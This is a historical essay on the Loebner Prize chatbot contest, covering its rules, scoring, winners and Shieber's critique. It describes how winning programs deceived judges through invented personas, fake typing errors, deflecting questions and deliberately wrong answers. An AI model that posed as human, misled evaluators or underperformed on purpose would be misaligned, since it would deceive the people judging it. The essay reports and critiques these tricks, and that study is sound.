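# The Loebner Prize as a precedent for AI benchmarks that reward trickery

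## How the Loebner contest was run and scored

The Loebner Prize, held annually from 1991 to 2019, was a contest for chatbots, which are programs that hold a conversation in text. Judges typed messages to partners they could not see. Some partners were programs and, until the last year, others were people. The program that seemed most human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. There were larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but no program ever won one.

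The contest was modelled on a thought experiment that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed notes with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber explained the reasoning in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994): people show their intelligence in how they converse, so a machine that passes for a person in conversation on any topic must count as intelligent too. A machine that fails may still be intelligent, because Turing meant the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence,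 not a necessary one.

*Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) also quotes Turing's forecast that by the year 2000 an "average interrogator will not have more than 70 percent chance" of telling computer from person after five minutes of questioning. A machine that met the forecast would fool the judge in at least three conversations out of ten, compared with five out of ten if the judge were guessing. People have often used 30 per cent as a pass mark, though Turing did not offer it as one.

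### From thought experiment to contest

In 1985 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, suggested to his friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist, that someone should stage Turing's test every year. Epstein later became executive director of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a Massachusetts research centre for behaviourist psychology, and set up the competition there. Loebner pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation paid for the first event.

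A committee spent almost two years designing the contest. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen chaired it at first, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later took over. Its members included the philosopher W. V. Quine and Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA had answered people by spotting keywords and turning their own words back into questions. According to Shieber, Loebner set only two conditions, that a competition be held every year and that a prize be awarded at each one. Because some program had to win even if it fooled nobody, the committee could not score the programs simply as pass or fail.

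The committee also dropped Turing's arrangement of one human against one machine. According to Epstein's own account, first published in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 13, No. 2, 1992), that arrangement would have been unfair to some entrants, because a program paired with a dull or eccentric human would have an easier time, and no pretesting could guarantee an even match. The committee therefore put all the programs and all the humans on separate terminals and had every judge visit every terminal. It called the humans "confederates", a term from social psychology, and told them to converse naturally and not to imitate machines.

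Nobody on the committee thought that a 1991 program could survive open questioning. Dennett told the audience at the contest that it was "still at the paper airplane stage", according to The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992). The committee therefore ran a restricted Turing test, with two rules to protect the programs. Shieber describes the first as a topic "strictly limited, both for the contestants and the confederates". Each terminal was labeled with one subject, and judges had to keep to it. The second rule forbade "trickery or guile" and told judges to chat just as they would with any human partner.

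Referees, including Shieber, were on hand to interpret both rules, and the night before the final they were still working out what the rules meant. Someone suggested asking whether you would say the same thing to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but asking whether it was bigger than a breadbasket counted as a trick.

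### The 1991 final

The Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first final on 8 November 1991. The museum had boasted of more than 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein conceded to Zimmer (1992) that the entries were "not many more than were accepted". The committee accepted six. It found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and it picked people without expertise in computer science. The judges were aged 19 to 48 and included a car mechanic, a hypnotist and a teacher.

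The plan was to have ten terminals, six for programs and four for confederates, with about fifteen minutes of conversation at each. Then the rented computers for the confederates failed. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with only two confederates. It also shortened the conversations so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Shieber reported that they lasted about seven minutes, while Epstein remembered the judges changing places about every thirteen. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfaction in relationships, and second-grade school subjects. One confederate, Cynthia Clay, talked about Shakespeare and the other, Lisette Gozo, about women's clothing.

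Each judge then filled in a form in two steps:

1. The judge wrote down the letters of all eight terminals in order, from least to most human-like. The program with the best average rank won the prize. (Epstein's account specifies the median.)
2. The judge drew one line through the ranking. Everything on one side of it the judge took for human, and everything on the other for a computer.

The line did not affect the prize. The committee wanted it to record the yes-or-no verdicts that a real Turing test would produce. Epstein had proposed using only the ranks to decide whether a program passed. It would pass if its median rank equalled or beat that of a human confederate.

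No program managed that. The two confederates came first and second overall, and a program by Joseph Weintraub came third. Its topic was whimsical conversation, and its technique drew heavily on ELIZA's. Weintraub received $1,500 and a bronze medal.

The headlines came from the lines the judges drew between programs and humans. Ten judges each assessed six programs, and in eight of the 60 judgements, or 13 per cent, the judge called a program human. Five of the eight went to Weintraub's program, two to the entry on relationships by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, and one to the program that simulated a seven-year-old. The other three programs fooled no one. Three judges also mistook Clay for a computer, at least one of them because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The Computer Museum's newsletter reports that four programs fooled somebody and two judges mistook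 a human for a computer, but Shieber agrees with Epstein, who directed the contest, on the counts given here.

Half the judges took the winner for a person, and Weintraub advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, on the committee's behalf, threatened to sue. The result is not comparable to Turing's forecast, which it appears to beat nine years early, because Turing's interrogator may ask anything and must choose between one human and one machine. The setting also seems to have mattered a good deal. Audience members watched the same conversations on large screens and could discuss them, and only five of the 77 forms they submitted marked Weintraub's program as human.

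The loss of two confederates also skewed the count. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were computers, and after the breakdown exactly two were human. A judge who followed this instruction and mistook a human for a computer therefore had to classify at least one program as human to reach the minimum of two. A judge could still mistake a program for a human without misjudging either of the real humans. With all four confederates present, a judge could have mistaken two of them for computers and still met the minimum without classifying any program as human. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the errors.

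Epstein disputed how much the instruction mattered. Two judges had ignored it and marked only one terminal as human. Three of the five judges whom Weintraub's program fooled had ranked it above one or both confederates, so the placing of the line had not forced their mistake. He reckoned that the instruction could have forced at most two mistakes. Shieber answered that those two cases were his point. They nearly agree on the numbers. Even without both cases, six of the 60 verdicts called a program human. The bias inflated a small total, but it cannot account for most of Weintraub's five votes.

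### How the rules changed

The later contests had no fixed rules. In a 2003 letter to Salon, Loebner wrote that each year's director had run the event with "no directions, instructions or supervision from me". The time judges had for questions rose and fell several times, so results from different years are hard to compare.

| Contest | Conversation time | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, Boston | about 15 minutes planned, about 7 allowed | eight terminals in turn, one topic each |
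| Third contest, San Diego | 10 minutes, then another 8 | eight terminals in turn, one topic each |
| 2000, Dartmouth College | about 15 minutes | six programs and four humans, ranked together |
| 2003, University of Surrey | 5 minutes | one partner at a time |
| 2004–2007 | 20 minutes or more per pair | a human and a program, compared |
| 2008–2009 | 5 minutes per pair | a human and a program at once |
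| 2010–2018 | 25 minutes per pair | a human and a program at once |

The judging panels also changed. In San Diego all eight judges came from the media, including the editor of Education Week (1993). At Dartmouth, judges ranked the ten contestants and rated them on "responsiveness" and "human quality", according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000).

The contest dropped its topic limit in 1995. In *How to Hold a Turing Test Contest*, Loebner (2009) explained that he wanted no restrictions at all because a program could win through a good choice of topic, and because someone had to rule on whether each remark was on topic.

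Loebner also came to prefer Turing's pairing of one human with one machine. He ran the 2004 contest in his apartment, with a drape between the judges and the human confederates. Each judge compared four programs with four humans, one pair at a time, and divided 100 points between the two. Some judges split the points 99 to 1 and others 55 to 45 for what may have been the same degree of confidence, so he recommended converting the scores into ranks. That year he also required entrants to supply the software through which the confederates typed. One such program garbled the humans' messages, a fault that makes the machine look better in a paired comparison.

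The contest's procedure had settled by 2011. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) describes a selection round in which 13 programs answered 20 set questions, such as whether an ant or an anteater is larger. The organisers dropped the weakest programs, a dozen staff and students voted for the most human-like answers from the rest, and four programs went through to the final. In each of the final's four rounds, each of the four judges met one program and one human confederate and had to say which was the computer. By the end, every judge had met every program and every confederate, and all the judges had identified the computer correctly in every round. Bruce Wilcox's Rosette won the bronze medal and $4,000 with a mean rank of 1.5 among the programs.

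### Bronze, silver and gold

At the start there were two prizes: the annual award, and $100,000 for a program that passed an unrestricted test, after which the contest would end. Critics objected that typed conversation was too shallow a test, and Loebner responded by adding an audio-visual condition to the grand prize. This left no reward for a program that passed the test in text alone. Powers (1998), in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*, describes the three-tier scheme that filled the gap:

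- **Bronze**, initially with $2,000, went each year to the most human-like program, however poor.
- **Silver**, with $25,000, was for a program that passed the Turing test in text.
- **Gold**, with $100,000, required a further test that involved sound and images. Only a program that had fooled half the judges could attempt it.

The requirement for the gold medal stayed vague. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a winner would have to look and sound like a person, but Loebner wrote in his own chapter that the program only had to handle pictures and sound as input, not produce them.

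Under the 2018 rules, a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. That year's final had four judges, each of whom questioned each program alongside a human for 25 minutes, so two wrong verdicts would have been enough. With so few judges, the result depends heavily on luck. If a program were so good that every judge could only guess, and the judges guessed independently, the chance that at least two of the four would choose wrongly is 11 in 16. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the medal almost a third of the time. A program that fooled each judge with a probability of only 30 per cent, the rate in Turing's forecast, would win silver in about 35 per cent of such finals.

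### Organisers and the end of the contest

The Cambridge Center administered the first contest, and Dennett stayed on as chair of the prize committee for the next few. He told Salon (2003) that he resigned after Loebner rejected revised rules that Dennett and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow had drafted. The contest then moved from host to host, and Loebner's private life put some of them off. Flinders University in Australia hosted it twice, and other hosts included Dartmouth College, London's Science Museum and the universities of Surrey, Reading and Exeter. Loebner directed several contests himself. In 2014 the AISB, a British learned society for artificial intelligence, took over and held the event at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a wartime codebreaker. Loebner died in 2016.

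The AISB dropped the Turing test format in 2019. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes a four-day public event with workshops for schoolchildren, an art exhibition and 17 chatbots on show. Visitors chatted with programs they knew to be programs and voted for the most human-like. There were no confederates, and no panel tried to tell humans from programs. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for the fifth time, and the contest did not return the following year.

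## How the winning programs fooled judges

Almost every program that won the Loebner Prize replied with text that somebody had written beforehand or that the judge had just typed. The builders' skill lay in getting the program to choose suitable text, and in making a bad choice look like something a person might do. Some builders were open about this. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1997) called his two entries for the 1996 contest, one of which won, "nothing more than glorious hacks".

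### Keywords and swapped pronouns

The basic method comes from ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1966) explained it by imagining a foreigner with little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". The foreigner can still reply, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The reply sounds sympathetic but requires no knowledge of what "unhappy" means.

ELIZA did the same thing by rule. It scanned the typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried the templates attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template matches "you" followed later by "me" and extracts the words between them. A second rule inserts those words into a stock frame, producing "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA sent a remark with no content or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation,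 a woman typed the word "Bullies", and ELIZA replied with a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The reply seems perceptive, but the program returned to her earlier remark only because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won in 1991, worked in much the same way. One judge typed that it had been a long day, that it was time for some fun and that the weather was unpleasant, and then asked for a joke to "lift the clouds". According to Shieber's analysis, the program began with a canned line, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it", which the word "weather" or "clouds" had probably triggered. It then added the stock opening "Why do you need to tell me" and repeated the judge's second sentence with the pronouns changed. The reply contained no joke, but half of it was on the subject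 and the other half closely followed the judge's words, so a judge who expected a person could take it for teasing.

A few minutes later the same judge typed, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" PC Therapist changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" throughout, and ended its reply with "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" Weizenbaum had called such swaps "unconditional", meaning that the program makes them regardless of the rest of the sentence. A person turning the judge's claim into a question would have left off "aren't you", which the judge had added only to seek agreement. Any sentence with a tag of this kind could therefore expose the program. Long sentences could also expose it, because PC Therapist would repeat the whole sentence after a few words such as "How do you know".

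Zimmer wrote that PC Therapist worked out the grammar of each sentence before it replied, but the program could not handle the phrase "aren't you". Hutchens could find no description of how it worked, and judged from the transcripts that it was probably just an ELIZA derivative.

Programs kept making remarks with no content for as long as the contest ran. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) includes an example from the selection round. When asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, a program called Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

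### Personas that excuse bad answers

Weintraub's best idea was to label his terminal "whimsical conversation". The other entrants in 1991 chose topics such as burgundy wines, on which a judge could tell a good answer from a bad one. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. PC Therapist could ignore a question or produce nonsense and still fit the label, and a judge could take a lucky apt reply as proof that it was a person. Epstein told Zimmer that people tolerate "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and accept them as human even when they talk nonsense.

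At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said that he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it word for word. Shieber pointed out that the rule against "trickery or guile" forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rule also forbade. He could not think of a legal way to catch his own program. Shieber thought that Weintraub had exploited a loophole elegantly and "heartily deserved to win".

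The whimsical style did affect people. Seibel (1992) interviewed one of the judges, Rose-Ann San Martino, in *Turing Test, Etc*. She felt that the program had a personality and felt "a sort of sadness" on learning that it was not a person. She had no such feelings about the program that posed as a seven-year-old girl named Lori. When she asked whether Lori went to school, the program replied, "I don't know." When she asked about math, it replied, "Acts are the way we make changes", and it repeated the sentence when she asked about learning to read. She told Seibel that it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". One of the ten judges nevertheless took it for human. Judges expect less knowledge and weaker grammar from a child, but they still expect her to know what every child knows, such as whether she goes to school.

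Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote about two decades earlier to test a theory of paranoia. PARRY played a paranoid patient. It was more elaborate than ELIZA and tracked both the conversation and a simulated state of mind, so that provocation made its replies angrier. It also had a story to bring up. In a sample that Hutchens reprints, the doctor types "Tell me more" and PARRY replies, "Do you know anything about bookies?", which leads to a grievance about an unpaid bet.

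Colby tested PARRY on psychiatrists. He gave them transcripts of typed interviews with the program and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulated patient. They did no better than chance. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the psychiatrists could not ask their own questions. Paranoid patients also often answer evasively or change the subject, so an expert would read the program's failures as symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that "responds exactly as does an autistic patient - that is, not at all". He added that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

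Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, built a persona with more care. His character was a night cleaner who could barely read, so he didn't follow the newspapers, and who missed prime-time television because of his shifts. He was also in trouble at work over a stolen radio. In the 1995 contest the cleaner complained of a bad stomach, and a judge asked, "are you taking pepto?" The program replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life." It had presumably matched "taking" to its lines about theft, but the mistake suited a worker under suspicion, and the judge went on to ask about the cleaning job. The effect lasted only while the questions stayed close to the story. A little later the program called the judge an asshole, and when the judge objected, it answered only "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me".

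The most successful persona was Eugene Goostman, a teenage boy from Ukraine. Judges could attribute his ignorance to his age and his flawed English to his nationality. The program, by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, came second in the 2008 Loebner contest, where it convinced Will Pavia, a journalist from The Times, that it was human. Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* quotes Pavia's account of later seeing the program's database, which had a file on the novelist Kurt Vonnegut and a list of plausible responses about the rapper Eminem.

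In June 2014 the University of Reading held a separate Turing test at the Royal Society in London, with several programs including Eugene, now presented as a 13-year-old. After five-minute conversations, ten of the 30 judges took it for a human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, wrote in OpenMind that they let judges ask anything "within the boundaries of courtesy" and warned them that some of the hidden humans might be children. The warning was reasonable, but it also made a 13-year-old more believable and discouraged rough questioning. A judge could have allowed for the persona by asking only questions that a boy of that age would find easy in any language, such as what happens to a glass when you drop it.

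### Steering and simulated flaws

Jason Hutchens wrote HeX, his winning entry, in February 1996. He allowed himself one month because he thought something was wrong with the contest if a program written that quickly could beat rivals developed over years. He began by reading transcripts of the earlier contests and found that the surest sign of a program was word-for-word repetition, and that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. He also drew on Whalen's notes about losing in 1995. The judges that year had ignored the subjects Whalen's program raised and had tolerated irrelevant remarks more readily than "I don't know".

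HeX went through each sentence the judge typed and tried these steps in order:

1. Search for keywords and send a stored reply, provided that HeX had not used it before.
2. Check for a standard trick, such as a sum or a nonsense word, and answer with a joke.
3. Generate a sentence from statistics about which words follow which, and send it if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
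4. Put the judge's own words into one of several hundred templates. "What is a glooble?" became "I don't know what a glooble is".

After a reply, HeX sometimes changed the subject to one it had answers ready for. If every step failed, it accused the judge of bad grammar. It also had a joke for judges who typed nothing.

The second step is the cleverest, because it gives a witty reply to the kind of gibberish that would have exposed PC Therapist, which made HeX look alert. Hutchens also gave the program his own background and made it quite rude, having read that the confederate who came first in 1994 credited his success to being irritable with the judges. In Hutchens's sample conversation the user asks, "so, what do you do?" HeX replies, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" and, when the user asks why, "Does there have to be a reason?" Both replies would fit almost any question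 of the same form. They seem human because people are sometimes facetious, and they protect the program because they leave the judge nothing to follow up. A judge who insisted on a straight answer and then asked a question that depended on it would have had a better chance of exposing the program.

Some programs imitated human typing as well as conversation. In the early contests the judges' screens showed each message letter by letter, so a program that typed evenly and without mistakes would have given itself away. Hutchens complained that he had to imitate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors to have a chance. In 1991, Weintraub's PC Therapist was already hitting wrong keys, backing up and correcting them. Seibel reports that another entry made a mistake, backed up and then typed the correction ten times faster than any human could. According to Hutchens, one entrant made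 his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. By 2008 the organisers' software was sending whole messages, so judges could see how long a reply took but not the individual keystrokes.

The year after his win, Hutchens entered a considerably more powerful program, and it came second.

### Very large stores of replies

Richard Wallace won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with A.L.I.C.E., which used ELIZA's approach on a larger scale. The A.L.I.C.E. Artificial Intelligence Foundation's *History of Alice* accepts the comparison and reports that A.L.I.C.E. had more than 40,000 "categories", each a pattern paired with a response, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. Wallace used the web to collect examples of what people type to a chatbot, which let him write replies to the common ones. The foundation concedes that no program in the contest had ever ranked above the humans.

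*Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2011), written by the builders of a rival program, describes how A.L.I.C.E. worked. The program simplified a sentence by rewriting it repeatedly, so that "Please tell me what you know about potatoes" became "What are potatoes", for which it had a reply. A judge who typed "I am an accountant" would get a sensible question about clients, then another about professional associations, whatever the judge answered. People ask such questions in small talk, where the answers seldom matter much.

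A.L.I.C.E. chose each reply from the latest message alone and kept no record of the conversation. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* reports Wallace's defence that people do the same, since they do not listen to each other and mostly give canned answers. That is partly true of the opening minutes of small talk, but even an ordinary question like "Why not?" makes sense only in light of the previous line. The simplest way to expose A.L.I.C.E. was to ask twice whether it had any siblings. Wilcox and Wilcox expected it to answer "Yes, I have a sister" both times, whereas a person would want to know why you were asking again.

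Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, versions of which won in 2005 and 2006, took its replies from what people had said to it earlier, so they had the rhythm of human chat but came from many different people. In the 2008 final, the philosopher Luciano Floridi opened by asking whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Jabberwacky replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." The human on the other side of the screen pointed out that the test did not allow hand-holding. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) show the program claiming to be from Estonia in one round and from California in the next. Within a single conversation, a judge could expose it by asking about anything it had just claimed.

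Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, which won five times, used the same scripting language as A.L.I.C.E. and a stock of replies that Worswick had built up over many years. Worswick has pointed out that a humanlike answer may be a less intelligent one, and an exchange from the 2008 final illustrates this. A judge asked both partners for the square root of 4,598,998. The human guessed "something over 2200" and said there was no calculator to hand. The program Jabberwacky replied "Of course!" and then, when the judge pressed for the number, "Iraklis." Both were wrong, as the correct answer is about 2,144.5. A program that gave the right figure at once would probably have lost the round, so a builder who wanted it to do well would have had to make it guess badly or refuse.

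### The best results against judges

| Program | Judges who took it for human | Format |
|---|---|---|
| PC Therapist, 1991 | 5 of 10 | about 7 minutes, one topic, no trick questions |
| Elbot, 2008 | 3 of 12 | 5 minutes, any topic, paired with a human |
| Suzette, 2010 | 1 of 4 | 25 minutes, any topic, paired with a human |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 (outside the contest) | 10 of 30 | 5 minutes, any topic, paired with a human |

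Elbot, by Fred Roberts of Artificial Solutions, fell one judge short of passing Turing's 30 per cent mark. It played a sarcastic robot, and io9's *Loebner Winner Doesn’t Believe Turing Test is Proof of AI* notes that it pointed out that it was a machine even while trying to pass for a human. A judge could easily take that for a person joking, since a program trying to pass for a human would presumably deny being a machine.

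The human confederates also helped. *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) reports that Eugene Goostman's one success that day came when it was paired with a woman who was not a native speaker of English, and that Elbot also beat her. At least two of the four wrong verdicts for these programs therefore involved the same confederate.

Scott Jensen, who had tested most of the entries in the preliminary round, commented under Shah's post that the finals judges "must have been idiots". His own test was to type "My car is red. What color is my car?" and then ask for the colour again in a separate message. Only Eugene passed, and it failed his other questions. Shah replied that judging is much harder when five minutes are divided between two partners than in a one-to-one chat. Jensen agreed, and said that this was how the format favoured the machines. In the round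 with the handshake question, the judge sent only five messages to Jabberwacky and three to the human. Floridi still found that a couple of questions were usually enough to tell machine from human, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the time limit.

Suzette, by Bruce and Sue Wilcox, had to last five times as long and had much more engineering behind it. Avatar Reality, which first funded the work, spent a quarter of a million dollars on the technology. The scripting language, ChatScript, grouped rules by topic and could return to an earlier topic when the current one ran out. One rule could cover a class of words, such as kinds of meat, where A.L.I.C.E. needed a separate rule for each. The program stored facts about the user, blocked any reply it had given in the last 20 exchanges, and detected when the user repeated a question. These features address real problems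 in conversation and removed the faults that had exposed earlier winners.

Suzette fooled one judge in the 2010 final by appearing to get annoyed. The judge asked who Suzette was voting for, meaning in the election for governor of California. The program had no answer and tried to deflect the question, so the judge kept repeating it. Suzette's replies noted the repetition, asked him to stop, became angrier and finally turned bored. The Wilcoxes had built in an "emotion chip", as they called it, which tracked how a conversation was going. The judge decided that such fitting emotions must be human, even though Suzette never answered the question. Weintraub had suggested repeating a question as a way to catch his program, but in this case the repetition helped Suzette pass as human.

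Later selection rounds tested memory more directly. In 2011 the University of Exeter told each entrant that a friend called Bob liked to play tennis, and several questions later asked for the name of the friend who liked tennis. The Wilcoxes' next program, Rosette, won that year. The Wilcoxes advised judges to avoid questions of fact or opinion, which a script can anticipate, and to ask for things that need understanding, such as how running differs from walking, what happens if you pour a lot of water onto a flat table, or a reply with an "x" at the end of every word. They expected programs to manage these too eventually.

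## The case against the contest and the replies

The most thorough criticism of the contest came from Shieber, one of its referees. He published it in 1994 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, and Loebner replied in the same issue. Shieber assumed that a machine which passed the full Turing test would be intelligent, setting aside the argument by philosophers such as Ned Block and John Searle that outward behaviour can never settle the matter. He asked whether a yearly prize was a sensible way to work towards such a machine.

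### What a prize is for

Shieber's model of a good prize was one for human-powered flight. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and in 1977 Paul MacCready's team won with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber thought the prize had worked for two reasons. It had a clear purpose, to draw people to a problem that nobody was working on, and by 1977 several teams were flying substantial distances. The task was also just beyond what people could do. Engineers in 1959 knew enough about aerodynamics, materials and the human body that winning took great ingenuity but no new basic science.

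Prize organisers can easily set a goal that is too hard. Nobody ever won the prize that a Paris newspaper offered around 1912 for flying to Versailles and back by muscle power without landing. At the time, a flight of one metre at a height of ten centimetres could win an award.

Shieber could find no clear purpose in the Loebner Prize. The application form said the contest was meant "to further the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Computerworld had quoted Loebner as saying that people discussed AI "but nobody was doing anything about it", though Shieber pointed out that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had several thousand members. If the aim was to educate the public, the contest instead produced headlines like "Computer fools half of human panel". Dennett had suggested to Shieber that the contest would teach people something about social psychology,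 if not about AI, but nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

Loebner answered that Computerworld had misquoted him, and that he had said nobody was doing anything about the Turing test. Salon's *Artificial stupidity*, a two-part account of the prize by the journalist John Sundman, quotes his reply at length. He said his primary purpose was "to develop the Turing Test itself". He argued that scholars had debated the test for decades without running it, so they had not faced the questions that running it would raise. He added that the word "lessons" in Shieber's title proved that the contest would advance the study of the test.

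The later contests give this some support. In The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2006), Loebner called the 1991 event "among the worst case studies" and listed what he had fixed since. Judges began comparing one human with one program, as Turing described, in 2004. That year's scoring gave the most influence to the judges who split their points most unevenly, so he switched to ranks in 2005. For 2006 he planned to supply the humans' typing software himself, because an entrant's version had garbled their messages. He had also required every participant, human or program, to open by claiming to be the human, to keep everyone focused on the task.

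Nobody would have found most of these faults through a thought experiment alone, but they are mainly faults in running a contest. The contest took thirteen years to return to Turing's own pairing of one human with one machine. The committee could also have known the most important lesson beforehand because, as Shieber pointed out, Dennett had warned in 1985 that restricting the judges' questions often leads people to overestimate programs drastically.

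Loebner's 2006 letter replied to Mark Halpern, who thought the improvements had, if anything, made the contests worse. Halpern had read almost all the later transcripts and saw no reason to change the conclusions he had drawn from the 1991 contest. He held that Turing's test was itself invalid, so copying it more faithfully did not help. That is an objection to Turing, however, and Loebner could be wrong about the test's validity but right that his contest had improved it.

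### Topic and task

The 1991 committee had tried to make the test feasible by limiting each terminal to one topic. Shieber argued that this confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money and taking down a spoken request to transfer funds are tasks within it. In 1994 a machine could do the first, but only a person could reliably do the second. Restricting a program to finance therefore does not make its job easier if people can still ask anything about finance. Shieber compared it to trying to make Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator easier to build by having it multiply only even numbers.

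The referees' trial questions about Washington illustrate the problem. "Are there any dogs in Washington?" seemed an odd question for a stranger on a plane, but "Are there many dogs in Washington?" sounded better. A question about marmosets in Washington seemed odd too. One about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed all right, but one referee wanted to rule it out because it was not strictly about the city. During the final, a judge asked Cynthia Clay, the confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called Governor Mario Cuomo of New York "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether the question was allowed, she answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

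Limiting each conversation to one subject spoiled the test without making conversation a manageable task. Turing's inference from conversation to intelligence holds only if the judge can raise any subject, because a program can prepare for one subject and know nothing about the rest.

Loebner came to agree on this point. In *Letters* (2003), he called the limit a "horrible rule" and asked how the contest, now that the rule had gone, differed from the exercise Turing described. One difference is the length of the conversations. *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (Shieber, 2014) discusses the Reading event at which Eugene Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges. Shieber wrote that Turing had in mind an open-ended conversation after which judges do no better than chance, whereas these judges had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations and still identified the program almost 70 per cent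 of the time. The Loebner finals of 2008 and 2009 were just as short, though the longer rounds from 2010 partly meet the objection.

### Springs on shoes

Without the topic limit, the contest required something that nobody in 1995 knew how to build. Shieber had already illustrated the effect of an annual prize in such a case by imagining one founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for the highest human-powered flight. A clever man wins the first contest by wearing big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, within a year, so everybody builds bigger springs for the next contest. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress.

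The announcement was aimed at Epstein, who had said after the 1991 final that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber replied that a contest was the wrong place to look for progress. Leonardo's flying machines were useless, but he also studied anatomy and the flight of birds, and that work mattered in the long run. A yearly flying contest would not have shown any of that progress. AI research had likewise produced many small results that gave no program an advantage in open conversation. Researchers had also learned how complex language is, which Shieber thought was why so few of them had entered.

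Epstein conceded little. In the introduction to the anthology he edited with colleagues, he still wrote that conversational programs had "by some measures" made relatively little progress since ELIZA. That reasonably describes most Loebner winners up to then, but it is weak evidence about the field, because most researchers had stayed away from the contest.

Loebner defended the annual award by arguing that it gave entrants time to work towards a distant goal, since there would be a prize every year along the way. He was partly right. Richard Wallace, who built A.L.I.C.E., told Salon that the annual prize "certainly motivated me", and both A.L.I.C.E. and Mitsuku took years of work. But much of that work went into writing more replies, which is what Shieber meant by bigger springs. The contest also did not particularly reward patience. Hutchens won with a program he had written in a month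 and lost a year later with a better one.

Loebner was also "not worried that the winning entries in early years are primitive", because he expected their weakness to encourage others to enter. But the second contest, in 1992, attracted only three programs, down from six, and Weintraub won again with the same program, now under the topic "men vs. women". Shieber wrote in a postscript that "bigger springs had prevailed." Entries later recovered, to more than 40 in 2002 by Salon's count. Even Loebner called them "pretty gruesome", and he had not read the previous year's transcripts. Stronger programs did eventually come, from hobbyists and small companies. Suzette and Rosette, which won in 2010 and 2011, were much better engineered than PC Therapist.

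Several readers explained in Salon's *Letters* (2003) why the large laboratories did not enter the Loebner contest. Tom Lee imagined a prize meant to encourage space travel that went to the best picture of a person standing on Mars. A man with Photoshop would beat NASA, and by entering, NASA would only lend the contest credibility. Mike Martucci recalled that in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for an electric motor measuring 1/64 of an inch on each side, hoping to prompt a new way of making very small things. The next year an engineer built one with conventional techniques and won the money.

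Loebner's most unusual argument was that trying to fly with springs could have been useful, because research often brings benefits outside the area it was aimed at. He gave the example of Mozart, who rode to Vienna by mail coach in 1781 and complained about what it had done to his backside. If people had made a serious effort to fly with springs, Loebner suggested, they might have understood stress and strain earlier and built more comfortable coaches.

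This reply has held up better than Loebner's others. Karl von Wendt, whose German company made Elbot, wrote to Salon that he had entered for fun and had learned some ways to improve the program. He saw a market for such programs on bank websites, for example, where a friendly assistant could answer questions and chat about the weather. Other people built chatbots in the scripting language that Wallace wrote for A.L.I.C.E. These by-products are useful, but the large language models that now converse fluently came from a different line of work, in which programs learn from huge amounts of text. Loebner had conceded that his prize might not be the straightest path to AI.

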